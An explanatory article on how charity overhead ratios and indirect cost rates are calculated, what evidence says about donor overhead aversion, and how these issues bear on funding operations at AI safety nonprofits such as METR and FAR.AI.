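# Charity overhead ratios and the funding of operations at AI safety nonprofits

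## What counts as overhead, and how is the ratio calculated?

A charity's overhead ratio is the share of its yearly spending that goes to management, administration and fundraising rather than to its programs. A charity that spends $2 million in a year, including $300,000 on overhead, has a ratio of 15%. Donors and rating agencies, especially in the United States, have long treated a low ratio as a sign of thrift, and some foundations limit how much of a grant can be spent on overhead.

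Critics reply that a charity needs accountants, working computers and competent managers, and that donors who penalise it for spending money on them make it worse at its job. In 2009, Ann Goggins Gregory and Don Howard gave this complaint its usual name, the nonprofit starvation cycle. Hewlett Foundation's *A step toward supporting the true cost of nonprofits’ work* recounts their argument that funders have unrealistic ideas of what it costs to run a charity, and that charities respond by skimping on systems and misstating their costs, which reinforces those ideas. Their article concerned charities in general. The argument less obviously fits AI safety nonprofits, meaning organisations whose main work is research, evaluation, policy or training aimed at reducing harm from advanced AI. These rely heavily on a few professional funders, and their results are hard to measure.

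### The three columns of Form 990

Most overhead ratios for US charities start from Form 990, the annual public return that tax-exempt organisations file with the IRS, the US tax authority. An article in Nonprofit Quarterly argues that the form's real readers are rating agencies, donors, funders and journalists, who look for overhead in Part IX, the statement of functional expenses. In this part, charities list their spending by kind, such as salaries, rent, travel and insurance, and divide each line among three columns: programme services, management and general, and fundraising. *Expense Allocation for Nonprofit Organizations*, by the accounting firm James Moore, explains that US accounting standards also require charities to classify expenses by both kind and function.

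The IRS instructions for the form divide expenses into three categories. Programme expenses pay for activities that further the charity's mission. Management and general expenses include accounting, auditing, human resources, general legal services, liability insurance, board meetings and, usually, the chief executive's pay. Fundraising expenses cover the cost of soliciting gifts and grants. For research organisations, two proposals that take the same amount of work can fall into different categories. The cost of winning a grant or contract is a programme expense if the funder is commissioning research to meet its own specific needs, but the cost of asking for money to support services to the general public is a fundraising expense.

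Many costs belong in more than one column, so the charity has to divide them. If a chief executive spends part of her time directly supervising programmes or raising money, the charity reports that share of her salary as programme or fundraising spending. The IRS gives the example of an employee who spends 40% of the time on fundraising and 60% on managing programmes. The charity must split the salary 40/60 and may not report all of it as programme spending just because most of it is. Rent has its own line, which a charity might divide by floor area or number of desks. Accountants can legitimately reach different figures from the same expenses because, where the accounting system does not already allocate them, the IRS accepts "any reasonable method of allocation", provided the charity reports accurately and documents the method.

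Write M for management and general expenses, F for fundraising expenses and T for total expenses. The overhead ratio is then

O = (M + F) / T

The economist Jonathan Meer uses the same definition in IZA World of Labor's *Are overhead costs a good guide for charitable giving?* and points out that the ratio is an average. Rent and basic office support are largely fixed, so a donor's next dollar will not be split between programmes and overhead in the same proportion.

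### The indirect cost rate

Funders who pay for a single project mostly work with a different number. Direct costs are the ones a project brings with it: by the test in Hewlett Foundation's *Hewlett Indirect Cost Policy* (2019), they would not arise if the project did not exist. Indirect costs are shared ones, such as rent, computer systems, finance, HR and legal work, which the organisation would bear in some amount anyway. (Hewlett counts the organisation's fundraising among them.) With I for a grant's indirect costs and D for its direct costs, the indirect cost rate is

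r = I / D

The denominator leaves out indirect costs, so the rate is always higher than their share of the whole grant. With direct costs D, indirect costs I and rate r, the grant totals D + I, or D(1 + r), and indirect costs make up r / (1 + r) of it. A 10% rate is 9.1% of the total and a 15% rate is 13.0%. Both rates are common. US federal rules let recipients without a negotiated rate charge up to 15% on awards issued since October 2024, according to MIT's *De Minimis Rate for Subawards*, except on money from the National Institutes of Health, where the ceiling went back to 10% in April 2026.

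Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, caps universities' indirect costs at 10% of direct costs, rather than 10% of the whole grant. Its *Policy on Indirect Costs* gives a sample calculation in which $10 of indirect costs is acceptable in a grant of $110 but too much in a grant of $100, because the direct costs are then only $90 and the rate is about 11%.

Funders also differ over what belongs in D. GiveWell (2023), a charity evaluator that also makes grants, gives the example of a grant with $100,000 of direct costs, including $40,000 that the recipient passes on to another organisation. GiveWell counts only the first $25,000 of that subgrant, so the base is $85,000. Overhead at 10% of the base is $8,500, or 7.8% of the whole $108,500 grant.

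### Why the two measures cover different money

Indirect costs can include programme spending as well as overhead, so a project's indirect costs are not necessarily its share of the organisation's overhead. In an IRS example, a charity has $50,000 of management expenses and a separate $100,000 pool of shared costs. Of the pool, $70,000 served programmes, $10,000 fundraising and $15,000 management, and the remaining $5,000 went on special events, which the charity reports elsewhere on the form. The entire pool is indirect cost, but the charity reports only $25,000 of it in the management and fundraising columns. The IRS warns that charities may not use this procedure to move true management expenses into other columns. Federal grant rules make a similar distinction between indirect and administrative costs. Monteux, a financial management specialist, cites official guidance that federal statutes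 usually leave indirect costs uncapped but sometimes cap administrative costs.

A hypothetical research nonprofit has two projects and a budget of $2 million. Its director spends 50% of her time supervising research, 30% on general management and 20% on fundraising. Researchers use ten of the twelve desks, and management uses the other two.

| Expense | Total | Programme | Management and general | Fundraising |
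|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A: researchers and computing | $900,000 | $900,000 | – | – |
| Project B: researchers and computing | $600,000 | $600,000 | – | – |
| Director's salary | $200,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Rent | $120,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 | – |
| Finance, HR, legal, insurance | $130,000 | – | $130,000 | – |
| Grant writer | $50,000 | – | – | $50,000 |
| Total | $2,000,000 | $1,700,000 | $210,000 | $90,000 |

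The overhead ratio is $300,000 / $2,000,000, or 15%. For the indirect cost rate, suppose the organisation charges each project only for its own researchers and computing, $1.5 million in all, and treats the other $500,000 as shared. The rate is then $500,000 / $1,500,000, or 33.3%. The shared costs are 25% of total spending, more than the 15% counted as overhead, because they include $200,000 for half the director's salary and the researchers' desks. These are indirect costs of the projects, but Form 990 “programme expenses” include them, so the overhead ratio does not.

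Now suppose the director rechecks her diary and decides she spent 80% of her time supervising research, with the rest split evenly between management and fundraising. The overhead ratio drops to 12%, although nobody's work or pay has changed. If she had decided on 20% for supervision, the ratio would have been 18%. Each tenth of her time moves the ratio by one percentage point because her salary is a tenth of the budget, as one salary can easily be in a small organisation.

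Her change of mind doesn't affect the indirect cost rate, as long as her salary stays in the shared pool. But that rate also depends on which costs the organisation bills directly to projects. If it bills half her salary and the cost of the researchers' desks that way, direct costs rise to $1.7 million and the indirect cost rate falls from 33.3% to 17.6%, while the overhead ratio stays at 15%.

### Restricted grants, general support and full cost

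A restricted grant may pay only for a named project or purpose. General support, also known as unrestricted funding, may pay for any part of the recipient's work, including accounting. Caps on indirect costs mostly apply to restricted grants. For instance, under its *Policy on indirect costs*, the donation platform Giving What We Can applies a 10% limit when it funds a particular project, but not when it funds an organisation's entire operations.

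A project's full cost is its direct costs plus its fair share of the organisation's shared costs. If the hypothetical nonprofit divides its shared costs in proportion to direct costs, Project A's share is $300,000 and its full cost is $1.2 million. A restricted grant that covers direct costs plus 10% for overhead would bring in $990,000, and the nonprofit would have to raise the remaining $210,000 elsewhere. If such grants were the only funding for both projects, $350,000 of shared costs would be uncovered. Charging supervision and desks to the grants as direct costs, where the funder allows it, would reduce that shortfall to $130,000.

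The Hewlett Foundation says it found, in inquiries with other funders, that grantees' true indirect costs nearly always exceed the limits funders set, though it gives no figure. Margaret A. Cargill Philanthropies, which has a cap itself, acknowledges in its policy that grantees often have to raise other money, share costs between projects or draw on unrestricted funds to run their programmes properly. A tight cap may hardly affect a grantee with plenty of general support, but one that relies on project grants can run short even when every project has a funder.

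### What AI safety nonprofits do, and what operations means in them

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies the most advanced AI agents to judge whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. METR's *Updates* for 2026 include evaluations of models before release, reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and testimony to the US Senate. FAR.AI, a research institute founded in July 2022, publishes papers and runs events. It had more than 40 staff when it advertised for a *Business Operations Manager* in 2026. Other organisations in the field write policy proposals or train newcomers.

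Operations is the work that keeps an organisation running. *Operations management in high-impact organisations*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours that draws largely on material from 2017, lists budgets and payments, recruitment, contracts, visas, offices, legal risk and events, and notes that the roles overlap with management and fundraising. Not all operations work counts as overhead. Someone who organises a research conference works in operations, but her salary can count as programme spending. Researchers may also do operations work. In *What new AI safety orgs get wrong about operations in year one*, an operations specialist who is new to AI safety warns that the researcher who founds an organisation often ends up running its operations, at the expense of research. If the accounts record that researcher's whole salary as programme spending, the organisation's overhead will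 look low because it has no dedicated operations staff.

Security is also part of operations, since some of these organisations have confidential access to unreleased models. METR (2026) reported that in March 2026 attackers found a researcher's web dashboard whose login check had silently failed. They took a key to publicly available models and over three weeks used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. The key had no spending limit, and METR's staff did not notice sooner because they were used to odd errors from their own large evaluations. After a separate round of attacks in May, METR hired a security lead and planned to add a full-time security engineer. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. An accountant could classify the security lead's salary as a management expense because security is a centralised service. They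 could also argue that part of it is a programme expense, since METR could hardly evaluate unreleased models without protecting its access to them.

The free credits also raise the overhead ratio, because an organisation that gets its computing as a gift has no bill to record and so reports lower total expenses. If the invented nonprofit received $200,000 of its computing free, its ratio would rise from 15% to 16.7%.

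Whether AI safety nonprofits lack operational capacity is a separate question from whether funders' reluctance to pay for overhead is the cause. Operational capacity means the people and systems for finance, hiring, legal work, management, offices, computing and security that let researchers work. A cap on indirect costs need not create a shortage, because general support may fill the gap, and any shortage may have other causes. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* (Linnik and Ismaili, 2026) drew on seven interviews and one written response, mostly from governance and field-building organisations. One participant had worked at a six-year-old organisation that had no written record of how it had made its decisions. Lack of money might explain that, but so might inexperience or the habit of hiring through personal connections, which most participants described. METR does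 not appear short of money. In August 2026 it reported commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months, a period that included both security incidents, although commitments are not cash in hand and METR may have secured much of the money after the attacks.

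## Does a low overhead ratio tell a donor anything useful?

Most donors never see what a charity does with their money, and the charity's own account of its achievements doubles as advertising. The overhead ratio at least comes from Form 990, which anyone can look up. Charity Navigator, one of the largest US rating sites, says it relies on the form because it is the only financial document charities have to publish, and because they all fill it in by the same instructions.

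Laurie Styron, who runs the watchdog CharityWatch, makes a fuller case in *Busting the Myths of "The Overhead Myth"* (2021). She points out that nobody has the staff to verify results on a large scale. Even a cursory three-hour review of each of 10,000 charities would take 30,000 hours, or about fifteen people working full time for a year. Honest figures can also mislead. A hunger charity working in a war zone will feed fewer people than one with good roads and reliable suppliers, but it may still be the better charity. And a charity that misses its target can quietly choose another one.

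Styron also thinks critics exaggerate what the ratio penalises. Training for programme staff and computers used in programmes count as programme spending, so a charity can buy plenty of both without looking wasteful. She is right about the accounting rules, but finance, HR and most legal work still count as overhead under them.

### Cancer Fund of America

The best evidence for defenders of the overhead ratio comes from charities that did very little charitable work. In 2015 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, and authorities from every state charged Cancer Fund of America and three other cancer charities with cheating donors out of more than $187 million. The charities had told donors that they supplied patients with pain medication, hospice care and transport to chemotherapy. According to the complaint, they spent the money on jobs for friends and relatives, cars, luxury cruises,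 college tuition and dating site memberships, while professional fundraisers often took 85% or more of each donation. Two of the four charities agreed to settle and dissolve. The case against Cancer Fund of America was still going on when the FTC announced the charges.

A donor who looked up the overhead ratio might not have noticed. The complaint also alleges that the charities reported over $223 million in donated goods, which they claimed to distribute abroad but merely passed along. Charities can count donated goods as programme spending, which raises total spending and lowers the overhead ratio. As a rough illustration, if overhead had taken 85% of the $187 million, adding $223 million of goods to programme spending would have lowered the ratio to about 39%, which is still high but no longer looks scandalous. CharityWatch avoids part of this problem by comparing fundraising costs with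 cash donations only.

Other cases were easier to spot. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Overhead Isn’t Everything* reports that the veterans' charity VietNow was spending 3% of its revenue on programmes in 2000, when its telemarketer faced charges of misleading donors. Styron cites a 2021 complaint against a group of commercial fundraisers who made 1.3 billion calls and kept as much as 90 cents of each dollar.

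### Where watchdogs draw the line

Watchdogs usually set a minimum for programme spending, which in effect caps overhead. The BBB Wise Giving Alliance's *BBB Standards for Charity Accountability* has one of the looser caps.

| Watchdog | Programme share | Overhead ratio | Cost of raising $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBB Wise Giving Alliance | at least 65% | at most 35% | at most $35 |
| CharityWatch, to count as “highly efficient” | at least 75% | at most 25% | at most $25 |
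| Charity Navigator, earlier threshold | at least 85% | at most 15% | – |
| Charity Navigator, later threshold | at least 70% | at most 30% | – |

It's hard to see a principle for choosing any of these numbers. Charity Navigator says it lowered its threshold because new evidence showed that a higher programme share does not always bring better results. It says it now checks whether a charity spends roughly as other charities do. The invented research nonprofit, with its 15% ratio, would have just reached the old 85% threshold. If its director had recorded 20% of her time as research supervision instead of 50%, the nonprofit would have missed it.

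BBB Wise Giving Alliance makes exceptions, so a charity over the limit can argue that it is new, that its cause carries a stigma, or that donors have restricted how it may use its money. The standards date from 2003, and the Alliance's *BBB Charity Standards Revision Project* set out a plan to release a new draft for comment in early 2026.

A few governments go further and limit overhead by law. Meer reports in IZA World of Labor that South Korea caps administrative and fundraising costs at 10% of the funds a charity raises, and that Austria allows tax deductions only for gifts to registered charities, which must keep certain administrative costs within 10% of donations. US courts have struck down some state and local limits as violations of free speech.

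### Cost per result

The simplest objection is that the ratio measures how a charity divides its spending, while donors presumably care about what the spending achieves. For example, two hypothetical charities, A and B, treat the same disease, each with a budget of $1 million. Charity B has a purchasing team and a decent finance system, so it pays much less than Charity A for drugs and transport.

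| | Charity A | Charity B |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead ratio | 10% | 25% |
| Programme spending | $900,000 | $750,000 |
| Programme cost per patient | $300 | $150 |
| Patients treated | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Total cost per patient | $333 | $200 |

A donor who ranks them by overhead picks A, which treats 2,000 fewer patients.

The example is rigged, of course, but the arithmetic behind it is general. If c is programme spending per result and O is the overhead ratio, the full cost of a result is

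C = c / (1 − O)

With 25% overhead against A's 10%, B treats more patients for the same donation if its programme cost per patient is more than one-sixth lower than A's. Styron concedes that the difference between 21% and 23% is not a reliable guide to impact, and by the same formula a programme cost 2.5% lower would offset it. Ordinary differences in overhead are therefore uninformative, but a very high ratio can be informative. To match A, a charity with 90% overhead would have to treat patients at a ninth of A's programme cost, which is hard to believe of any charity doing similar work.

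### The next dollar

The overhead ratio is an average, so it can mislead even a donor who cares only about where the next dollar goes. Steinberg's *Should donors care about fundraising?* (1986) is an early source for this objection. Meer applies it to rent and other fixed costs, and also to fundraising.

Suppose a charity that spends F thousand dollars on fundraising receives D(F) = 40√F thousand dollars in donations. Each extra dollar of fundraising brings in less than the one before. The charity has most left for its programmes when it stops at the point where one more dollar raises exactly one dollar:

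D′(F) = 20/√F = 1, so F = 400

At that point it spends $400,000 to raise $800,000, so half of what it raises goes on fundraising, which looks bad. If someone then sends an unsolicited cheque for $1,000, the cheque doesn't change how much another round of letters would bring in, so the charity has no reason to send more. If its management costs are also fixed, the whole $1,000 goes to programmes.

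Tinkelman examined three large data sets in *The Decision-Usefulness of Nonprofit Fundraising Ratios* and found results consistent with the theory that a nonprofit's past average fundraising ratio differs from the ratio on its future spending.

The argument assumes that the charity is trying to maximise what it has left for programmes. It fails in the worst cases. If a telemarketer takes 85% of every donation it collects, it will take 85% of the next dollar too, and the donor should decline. The argument also assumes a small gift. A grant that doubles an organisation's budget will probably require more accounting, hiring and management, and AI safety nonprofits with only a few funders receive grants that are large compared with their budgets.

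Woods Bowman, a professor of public services management, treated overhead as the price of giving in a 2006 study that Stanford Social Innovation Review summarised. With a 15% overhead ratio, a dollar of programme spending costs a donor about $1.18. Bowman argued that nobody can call that price high without knowing what it buys, and that comparing different organisations' ratios is like comparing the price of water with that of diamonds. New organisations, expensive programmes such as international services, and unpopular causes can all need more overhead. Small organisations can also have higher ratios, since a $30,000 audit is 6% of a $500,000 budget but 0.3% of a $10 million one.

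He recommended checking that a charity's ratio does not rise over time. This avoids comparing charities that do different kinds of work, but it can still be misleading. A young organisation that hires its first finance manager will look worse than it did the year before, and one that changes how it divides its director's salary between programmes and overhead may look better without spending any differently.

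### The “Overhead Myth”

These arguments reached a wide public in 2013 through a TED talk by Dan Pallotta, who had built a business organising large charity fundraising events. He argued that donors do harm by expecting charities to pay low salaries and spend little on marketing. The case for marketing is that it can pay for itself. A charity that spends $60 to raise an extra $100 has $40 more for its work, despite a very poor fundraising ratio.

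Whether the world has $40 more depends on where the $100 came from. Styron notes that American giving has stayed at about 2% of GDP since the mid-twentieth century, and concludes that charities are mostly competing for the same money. If the donor would otherwise have given the $100 to a similar charity that spent nothing to raise it, the cause is $60 worse off. The steady share is some evidence for Styron's conclusion, but it doesn't show whether a particular campaign attracts new money, or whether giving would have fallen without the fundraising.

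In June 2013 the heads of three US charity information bodies, BBB Wise Giving Alliance, GuideStar and Charity Navigator, published an open letter against what they called the overhead myth. In the letter, *To the Donors of America*, Taylor, Harold and Berger (2013) called the ratio “a poor measure of a charity’s performance” and said many charities should spend more on overhead. They asked donors to look at transparency, governance, leadership and results instead. They still considered the ratio useful “at the extremes”, for detecting fraud and poor financial management.

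Part of their evidence was a comparison of charities that GiveWell had reviewed. In 2011, the charities GiveWell recommended had average overhead of 11.5%, compared with 10.8% for those it did not recommend. This is weak evidence that overhead helps, because the gap is under one percentage point and the charities GiveWell reviewed are not a representative sample of all charities. But it is consistent with the more modest claim that a donor could not have found GiveWell's recommended charities by looking for low overhead.

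The letter worried some people who accepted much of its argument. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Overhead Debate* (2013), the accounting professor Brian Mittendorf observed that the letter appeared in a year when newspapers were investigating embezzlement and charities that spent almost nothing on their missions. He also noted that charities accused of misconduct had begun to cite it in their defence. Mittendorf thought donors would take the letter as an instruction not to examine charities' finances, and suggested instead giving them more financial detail, such as spending on advertising, salaries and legal fees, which charities already have to compile.

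Charity Navigator has since reduced the ratio's role. In 2023 it dropped the separate percentages for administrative and fundraising expenses from its scoring, but it kept the programme expense percentage, which is 100% minus the overhead ratio. Its *Giving with Confidence* (2026) describes a system of 49 metrics covering finances, results, leadership and workplace culture. Its *Spring 2026 Rating Methodology Update* (2026) kept the existing metrics and added a tool for reporting results, including cost per outcome.

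CharityWatch has complained that donors take a four-star rating as a sign of efficiency, even though the entire accountability and finance category made up only 32% of a charity's score and contained 25 data points of unclear weight.

### Comparing results instead

GiveWell and others in the effective altruism movement, which looks for ways to do the most good per dollar, want donors to compare what charities achieve for their total spending. Overhead then matters only as part of the cost. A donor choosing between the two invented charities this way would compare the $333 with the $200 and could ignore the overhead ratios of 10% and 25%.

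This seems right in principle, and it answers the question donors have, but it needs results that someone can count and compare. Meer points out that it is far easier to tell whether a food pantry feeds people than whether a charity is spending well on long-term disease research. Styron accepts that GiveWell can do this kind of work for a limited number of charities, but doubts that anyone could do it for tens of thousands. Charity Navigator's new tool reduces the work by having charities enter their own results and label each figure a guess, an estimate or a direct measurement. Reviewers may suggest improvements before publication, but the figures still come from organisations that want a good rating. AI safety research also mostly has no equivalent of a patient treated, so there is often no result to divide the cost by.

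Even when donors have no comparable results to go on, an overhead ratio of 12% doesn't show that a charity is better than one at 18%. But an unusually low or high ratio can give donors a reason to ask about the accounts. BBB Wise Giving Alliance's *Wise Giving Guide* (2026) tells donors to treat a promise that 100% of donations go to programmes as a red flag, since every legitimate charity has administrative and fundraising costs and at best another donor is covering them. Under the Alliance's standards, a charity that reports no such costs will usually fail the test for accurate accounts. A ratio of 60% might mean a fraud, a bad contract with a telemarketer or an organisation in its first year, and a donor has to ask which.

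A normal ratio doesn't prove that a charity is well run, because one with respectable accounts can still have theft or a negligent board. It is still an easy first check for someone deciding whether to trust a caller asking for money. Styron defends the ratio mainly for such donors, and she notes that large foundations may have full-time staff to vet applicants. The professional funders who pay for much AI safety work can ask to see the budget itself.

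## Do donors give less when overhead is higher?

Nearly two-thirds of Americans think charities spend too much on overhead, according to Jonathan Meer's review for IZA World of Labor. In a 2018 Grey Matter Research survey, cited in *Is “overhead” a tainted word?* (Qu and Levine Daniel, 2020), nearly 60% of American donors thought so. On average, the donors surveyed thought 19% was a reasonable overhead ratio, down from 22% in 2012, and believed a typical charity spent 28%.

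People who complain about administrative spending in a survey may still give, though. The concern for charities is overhead aversion, which is donors' reluctance to give when part of the money pays for administration or fundraising.

### A $100 choice and 40,000 letters

The best-known evidence comes from *Avoiding overhead aversion in charity* (Gneezy, Keenan and Gneezy, 2014). In its first experiment, 449 undergraduates in southern California, who took part for course credit, each chose which of two real charities should get $100. The options were charity: water, which provides clean water in developing countries, and Kids Korps USA, which gets young people to volunteer. The researchers then picked one student at random and made the donation that student had chosen, so any choice could count. Kids Korps always had no overhead. The overhead for charity: water differed between groups and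 was real, so at 50% the charity would receive only $50.

With no overhead, 73% of students chose charity: water. At 5% overhead 67% did, a drop that could be due to chance, and at 50% only 49% did. Two other groups saw the same overhead levels but learned that someone else had already covered the cost, so charity: water would get the full $100. When the covered overhead was 50%, 71% chose charity: water, almost as many as with no overhead.

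Gneezy and colleagues conclude from this last result that donors dislike overhead because they want their own money to go directly to the cause, not because they judge the charity to be inefficient. If donors saw overhead as a sign of waste or corruption, it shouldn't help that somebody else had paid for it, since the charity would be just as wasteful as before. But the students found a charity whose overhead somebody else covered as attractive as one that had none, which fits a wish for personal impact.

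This argument has weaknesses. When nobody covered the 50% overhead, charity: water got half as much money, so a student who cared only about results, and not about who paid for what, would also have had good reason to switch to Kids Korps. News that another donor has paid the overhead might also reassure people that the charity is sound. With only about 90 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a remaining gap of ten percentage points.

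The same team tested the idea on real donors. In spring 2013 an education foundation wrote to 40,000 Americans who had given to similar causes in the previous five years, asking for $20, $50 or $100 towards projects that cost $20,000 each. A quarter of them got only this appeal. The rest also learned that a private donor had given $10,000, which the foundation described as seed money, as a fund to match donations dollar for dollar, or as a grant to cover all the overhead costs of raising the money.

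| Description of the $10,000 | Share who gave | Average gift | Total raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 3.36% | $23.93 | $8,040 |
| Seed money | 4.75% | $27.83 | $13,220 |
| Matching fund | 4.41% | $27.69 | $12,210 |
| Covers overhead | 8.55% | $27.04 | $23,120 |

Covering overhead raised 75% more than seed money did because more people gave. The average gift was about the same.

This is a large effect on real donations, but no recipient learned the foundation's overhead ratio, and none faced a higher one than anybody else. The letters therefore show that donors like an offer of overhead-free giving, but not quite that high overhead puts them off. Gneezy and colleagues acknowledge that mentioning overhead may itself have changed people's behaviour, and that the extra money may have come at the expense of other charities. Overhead-free appeals also require at least one donor willing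 to pay for the overhead, and Gneezy and colleagues worry that such appeals could make overhead even less popular.

### Impact or efficiency?

Charles, Sloan and Schubert (2020), in *If Someone Else Pays for Overhead, Do Donors Still Care?*, ran a similar experiment online with people who weren't students. When donors had to pay for overhead themselves, they again gave less as it rose. Covering the overhead removed this aversion at a ratio of 67%, as it had for the students, but not at 33%. This is odd, because donors who care only about where their own money goes should mind covered overhead no more at 33% than at 67%. One of the two results may be a fluke, but the experiment doesn't show which.

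A field experiment in Germany contradicts the personal-impact account more directly. For *What drives overhead aversion in charity?*, Cagala, Rincke and Tuset Cueva (2023) worked with two districts of the Protestant Church in Bavaria. The districts write to all their adult members once a year asking for donations to a local church fund, typically for projects such as repairing organs and historic windows. In 2016 a scheme refunded some of the districts' fundraising costs, so they could announce lower expenses. They told some members that this was a gain in efficiency and others that it let each donation do more for the cause.

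The letters also suggested a donation of €5 to €100, depending on income. The researchers used members' incomes and past donations to predict who would have given at least the suggested amount anyway. When these committed members got the efficiency message, they gave 21% more than similar people in the control group, and the share who gave more than the suggested amount rose from 28.5% to 42.7%. They did not respond to the impact message. Less committed members did not respond to the efficiency message, and the impact message made them less likely to give, perhaps because they felt that somebody else was already paying. Across all members, neither message significantly changed the average donation.

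Cagala and colleagues suggest that the committed donors they studied may differ from the Californian students because these donors have a long relationship with the church. Their own conclusion also has a weakness, since it depends on members having understood each message as the researchers intended, even though both messages described the same refund.

An experiment in Ireland fits the impact account better. Researchers asked 1,032 people to divide €10 between themselves and charities with different budgets, and each participant had a one in ten chance of having a choice carried out. Each percentage point of ordinary overhead reduced the average gift by about 5.5 cents. Each percentage point spent on legally required administration still reduced it by 4.3 cents, even though a charity can't avoid that spending and it doesn't indicate bad management.

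Both motives probably exist, and donors may not distinguish between them. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Psychology of Overhead Aversion*, an economist who knows that only a gift's overall impact should matter admits to minding overhead anyway, because it would feel bad to pass the charity's chief executive in first class on the way to an economy seat.

### How high is too high?

In *How High Is Too High?*, Hung, Berrett and Ma looked for the level of overhead at which donors begin to object. In July 2022 they showed an appeal from an invented charity to 1,529 Americans from an online panel. Half saw a human services charity and half a health care charity, with overhead of 5%, 20%, 35% or 50%, the last a level few charities reach. The researchers asked participants how much someone like them would give each month, up to $100, and then asked why.

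| Overhead ratio | Average monthly gift | Participants who complained about overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $13.78 | – |
| 20% | $11.77 | 15 of 394 |
| 35% | $11.08 | 58 of 397 |
| 50% | $10.05 | 124 of 403 |

The researchers put the threshold at 35% because that is the lowest ratio at which the average gift was significantly smaller than at 5%. But the largest drop, $2.01, came between 5% and 20%, and the average fell by only another 69 cents between 20% and 35%. At 35% the total gap became large enough for a statistical test to detect in a sample of this size. With more participants, the threshold might well have been 20%. Participants' trust in the charity, measured separately, had already fallen significantly at 20%.

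The same caution applies to their finding that donors tolerate more overhead in health care, where the threshold was 50%, than in human services, where it was 35%. The drops at those thresholds were similar ($3.21 and $3.69), and the health care result was only just significant.

The size of the effect is more useful than the threshold. When overhead rose from 5% to 50%, the average gift fell by only 27%, even though a donor would have to give $2 instead of $1.05 to fund a dollar of programme spending. At 50% overhead, about seven in ten participants still explained their decision without complaining about overhead. The gifts were hypothetical, though, and people may be more generous when they imagine giving than when they have to give.

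### Seeing one charity or two

People use the overhead ratio even though cost per patient, or per life saved, would be much more informative. Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014) argue in *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* that people give a fact more weight the easier it is to evaluate. Someone who has never looked at a charity's accounts can still tell that 60% overhead is a lot, because the scale runs from 0 to 100%. The same person can't tell whether $4,000 per life saved is cheap or expensive without another charity to compare it with.

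Caviola and colleagues tested whether donors rely on overhead ratios because they are easy to evaluate. People who saw one charity on its own relied heavily on its overhead ratio, but those who saw two side by side gave according to cost-effectiveness. Spiteri (2022), in *Does the evaluability bias hold when giving to animal charities?*, repeated the study with charities for people and for animals and confirmed both results. Ease of evaluation isn't a complete explanation, because in a second study Caviola and colleagues found that people also seem to value low overhead for its own sake.

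Other experiments appear to show the reverse, with people less averse to overhead when they see only one charity. In June 2020 researchers described to 737 Americans a single invented covid relief charity with overhead of either 1% or 28%. Participants said they would give between $41 and $46 on average, with no significant difference between the groups, and only 13% to 17% ranked the charity's costs as the most important factor. The aversion was much clearer when other participants had to choose between two charities with different overhead ratios.

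The results for pairs of charities are compatible. People in the 2014 study could compare cost-effectiveness and used it, while people choosing between the covid charities saw an obvious difference in overhead and used that. A side-by-side comparison therefore seems to help only if it includes a better measure than overhead. The disagreement over charities seen alone is harder to resolve. Perhaps 28% isn't high enough to worry people who have nothing to compare it with.

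### Calling it something else

If donors dislike overhead partly because they don't know what it pays for, explaining it should reduce their aversion. Qu and Levine Daniel tested this on 1,482 people who had donated to a charity in the past five years. Participants imagined giving $100 after a natural disaster, either to Organisation A, which provided food, water and emergency care, or to Organisation B, which rebuilt homes and prepared for future disasters.

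When both charities had 5% overhead, 72% of the first group chose A. In the second group, A's overhead was 26%, and 39% chose it. The third group saw the same figures but was also told that A spent its overhead on building “long-term organizational capacity” and B on maintaining a functioning organisation, and 48% chose A. The fourth group read the same explanation without the word “overhead”, and 55% chose A.

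With the new wording, A regained 16 of the 33 percentage points it had lost, about half. The evidence for the last step is weaker than for the others, because dropping the word had only a marginally significant benefit once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. B's explanation was also rather less inspiring than A's, so some people may have preferred capacity building to maintenance without liking overhead in general any more than before.

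The researchers also asked participants for examples of overhead, and nearly half couldn't give one that was even close. These participants were the least suspicious of overhead. Among them, A's share fell from 70% to 58% when its overhead rose, compared with a fall from 77% to 21% among those who mentioned salaries. So donors who know roughly what overhead means may object to it more strongly, at least if they think of it as pay.

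*Charitable Organizations' Cost Disclosure Mitigates Overhead Aversion* describes an experiment in which people viewed a charity more favourably when they saw what its overhead consisted of, though a more favourable view may not lead them to donate.

### Donations also change the ratio

Other studies compare charities' published accounts with the donations they receive, and often find that charities with less overhead get more money. But researchers could expect this result even if no donor had ever looked at an overhead ratio.

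Suppose a charity has fixed administrative costs of F dollars a year and spends a share v of each donated dollar on other overhead, such as processing gifts. It has no other income and spends everything it receives. If donations are D, its overhead is F + vD, and its overhead ratio is

O = (F + vD) / D = F/D + v

A charity's overhead ratio falls as donations grow if some of its overhead is fixed. For example, consider three charities that each have $100,000 in fixed overhead, plus overhead equal to 5% of donations. The one that receives $500,000 has a ratio of 25%, the one that receives $1 million has a ratio of 15%, and the one that receives $2 million has a ratio of 10%. A researcher who plotted these charities would see donations double as the ratio fell from 25% to 15%, and might conclude that donors give more because overhead is lower, even though donors in this example pay no attention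 to overhead.

Following a single charity over several years doesn't solve the problem, because a good year for donations also lowers its ratio. Comparing this year's donations with last year's ratio doesn't solve it either, because charities that were large last year are mostly still large. The bias can also work in the other direction. If a charity hires more fundraisers and they raise more money, its overhead and its donations may both go up. A researcher writing in the business magazine Comstock's reports that lower overhead ratios lead to fewer donations, and sees this as evidence that the starvation cycle harms charities. An obvious possible explanation is that charities with lower ratios spend less on fundraising.

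Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies, find that the overall relationship is negative. Hung, Hager and Tian (2023), in *Do donors penalize nonprofits with higher non-program costs?*, covered 30 studies and attributed their conflicting results to differences in research design, type of donor and measure of overhead. Hung, Lu and Hung (2026), in *Are Donors Sensitive to the Price of Giving?*, combined 386 estimates from 52 studies. They used the price of giving, which is Bowman's $1.18 with tax relief added. If t is the donor's marginal tax rate, a dollar of programme spending costs the donor

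P = (1 − t) / (1 − O)

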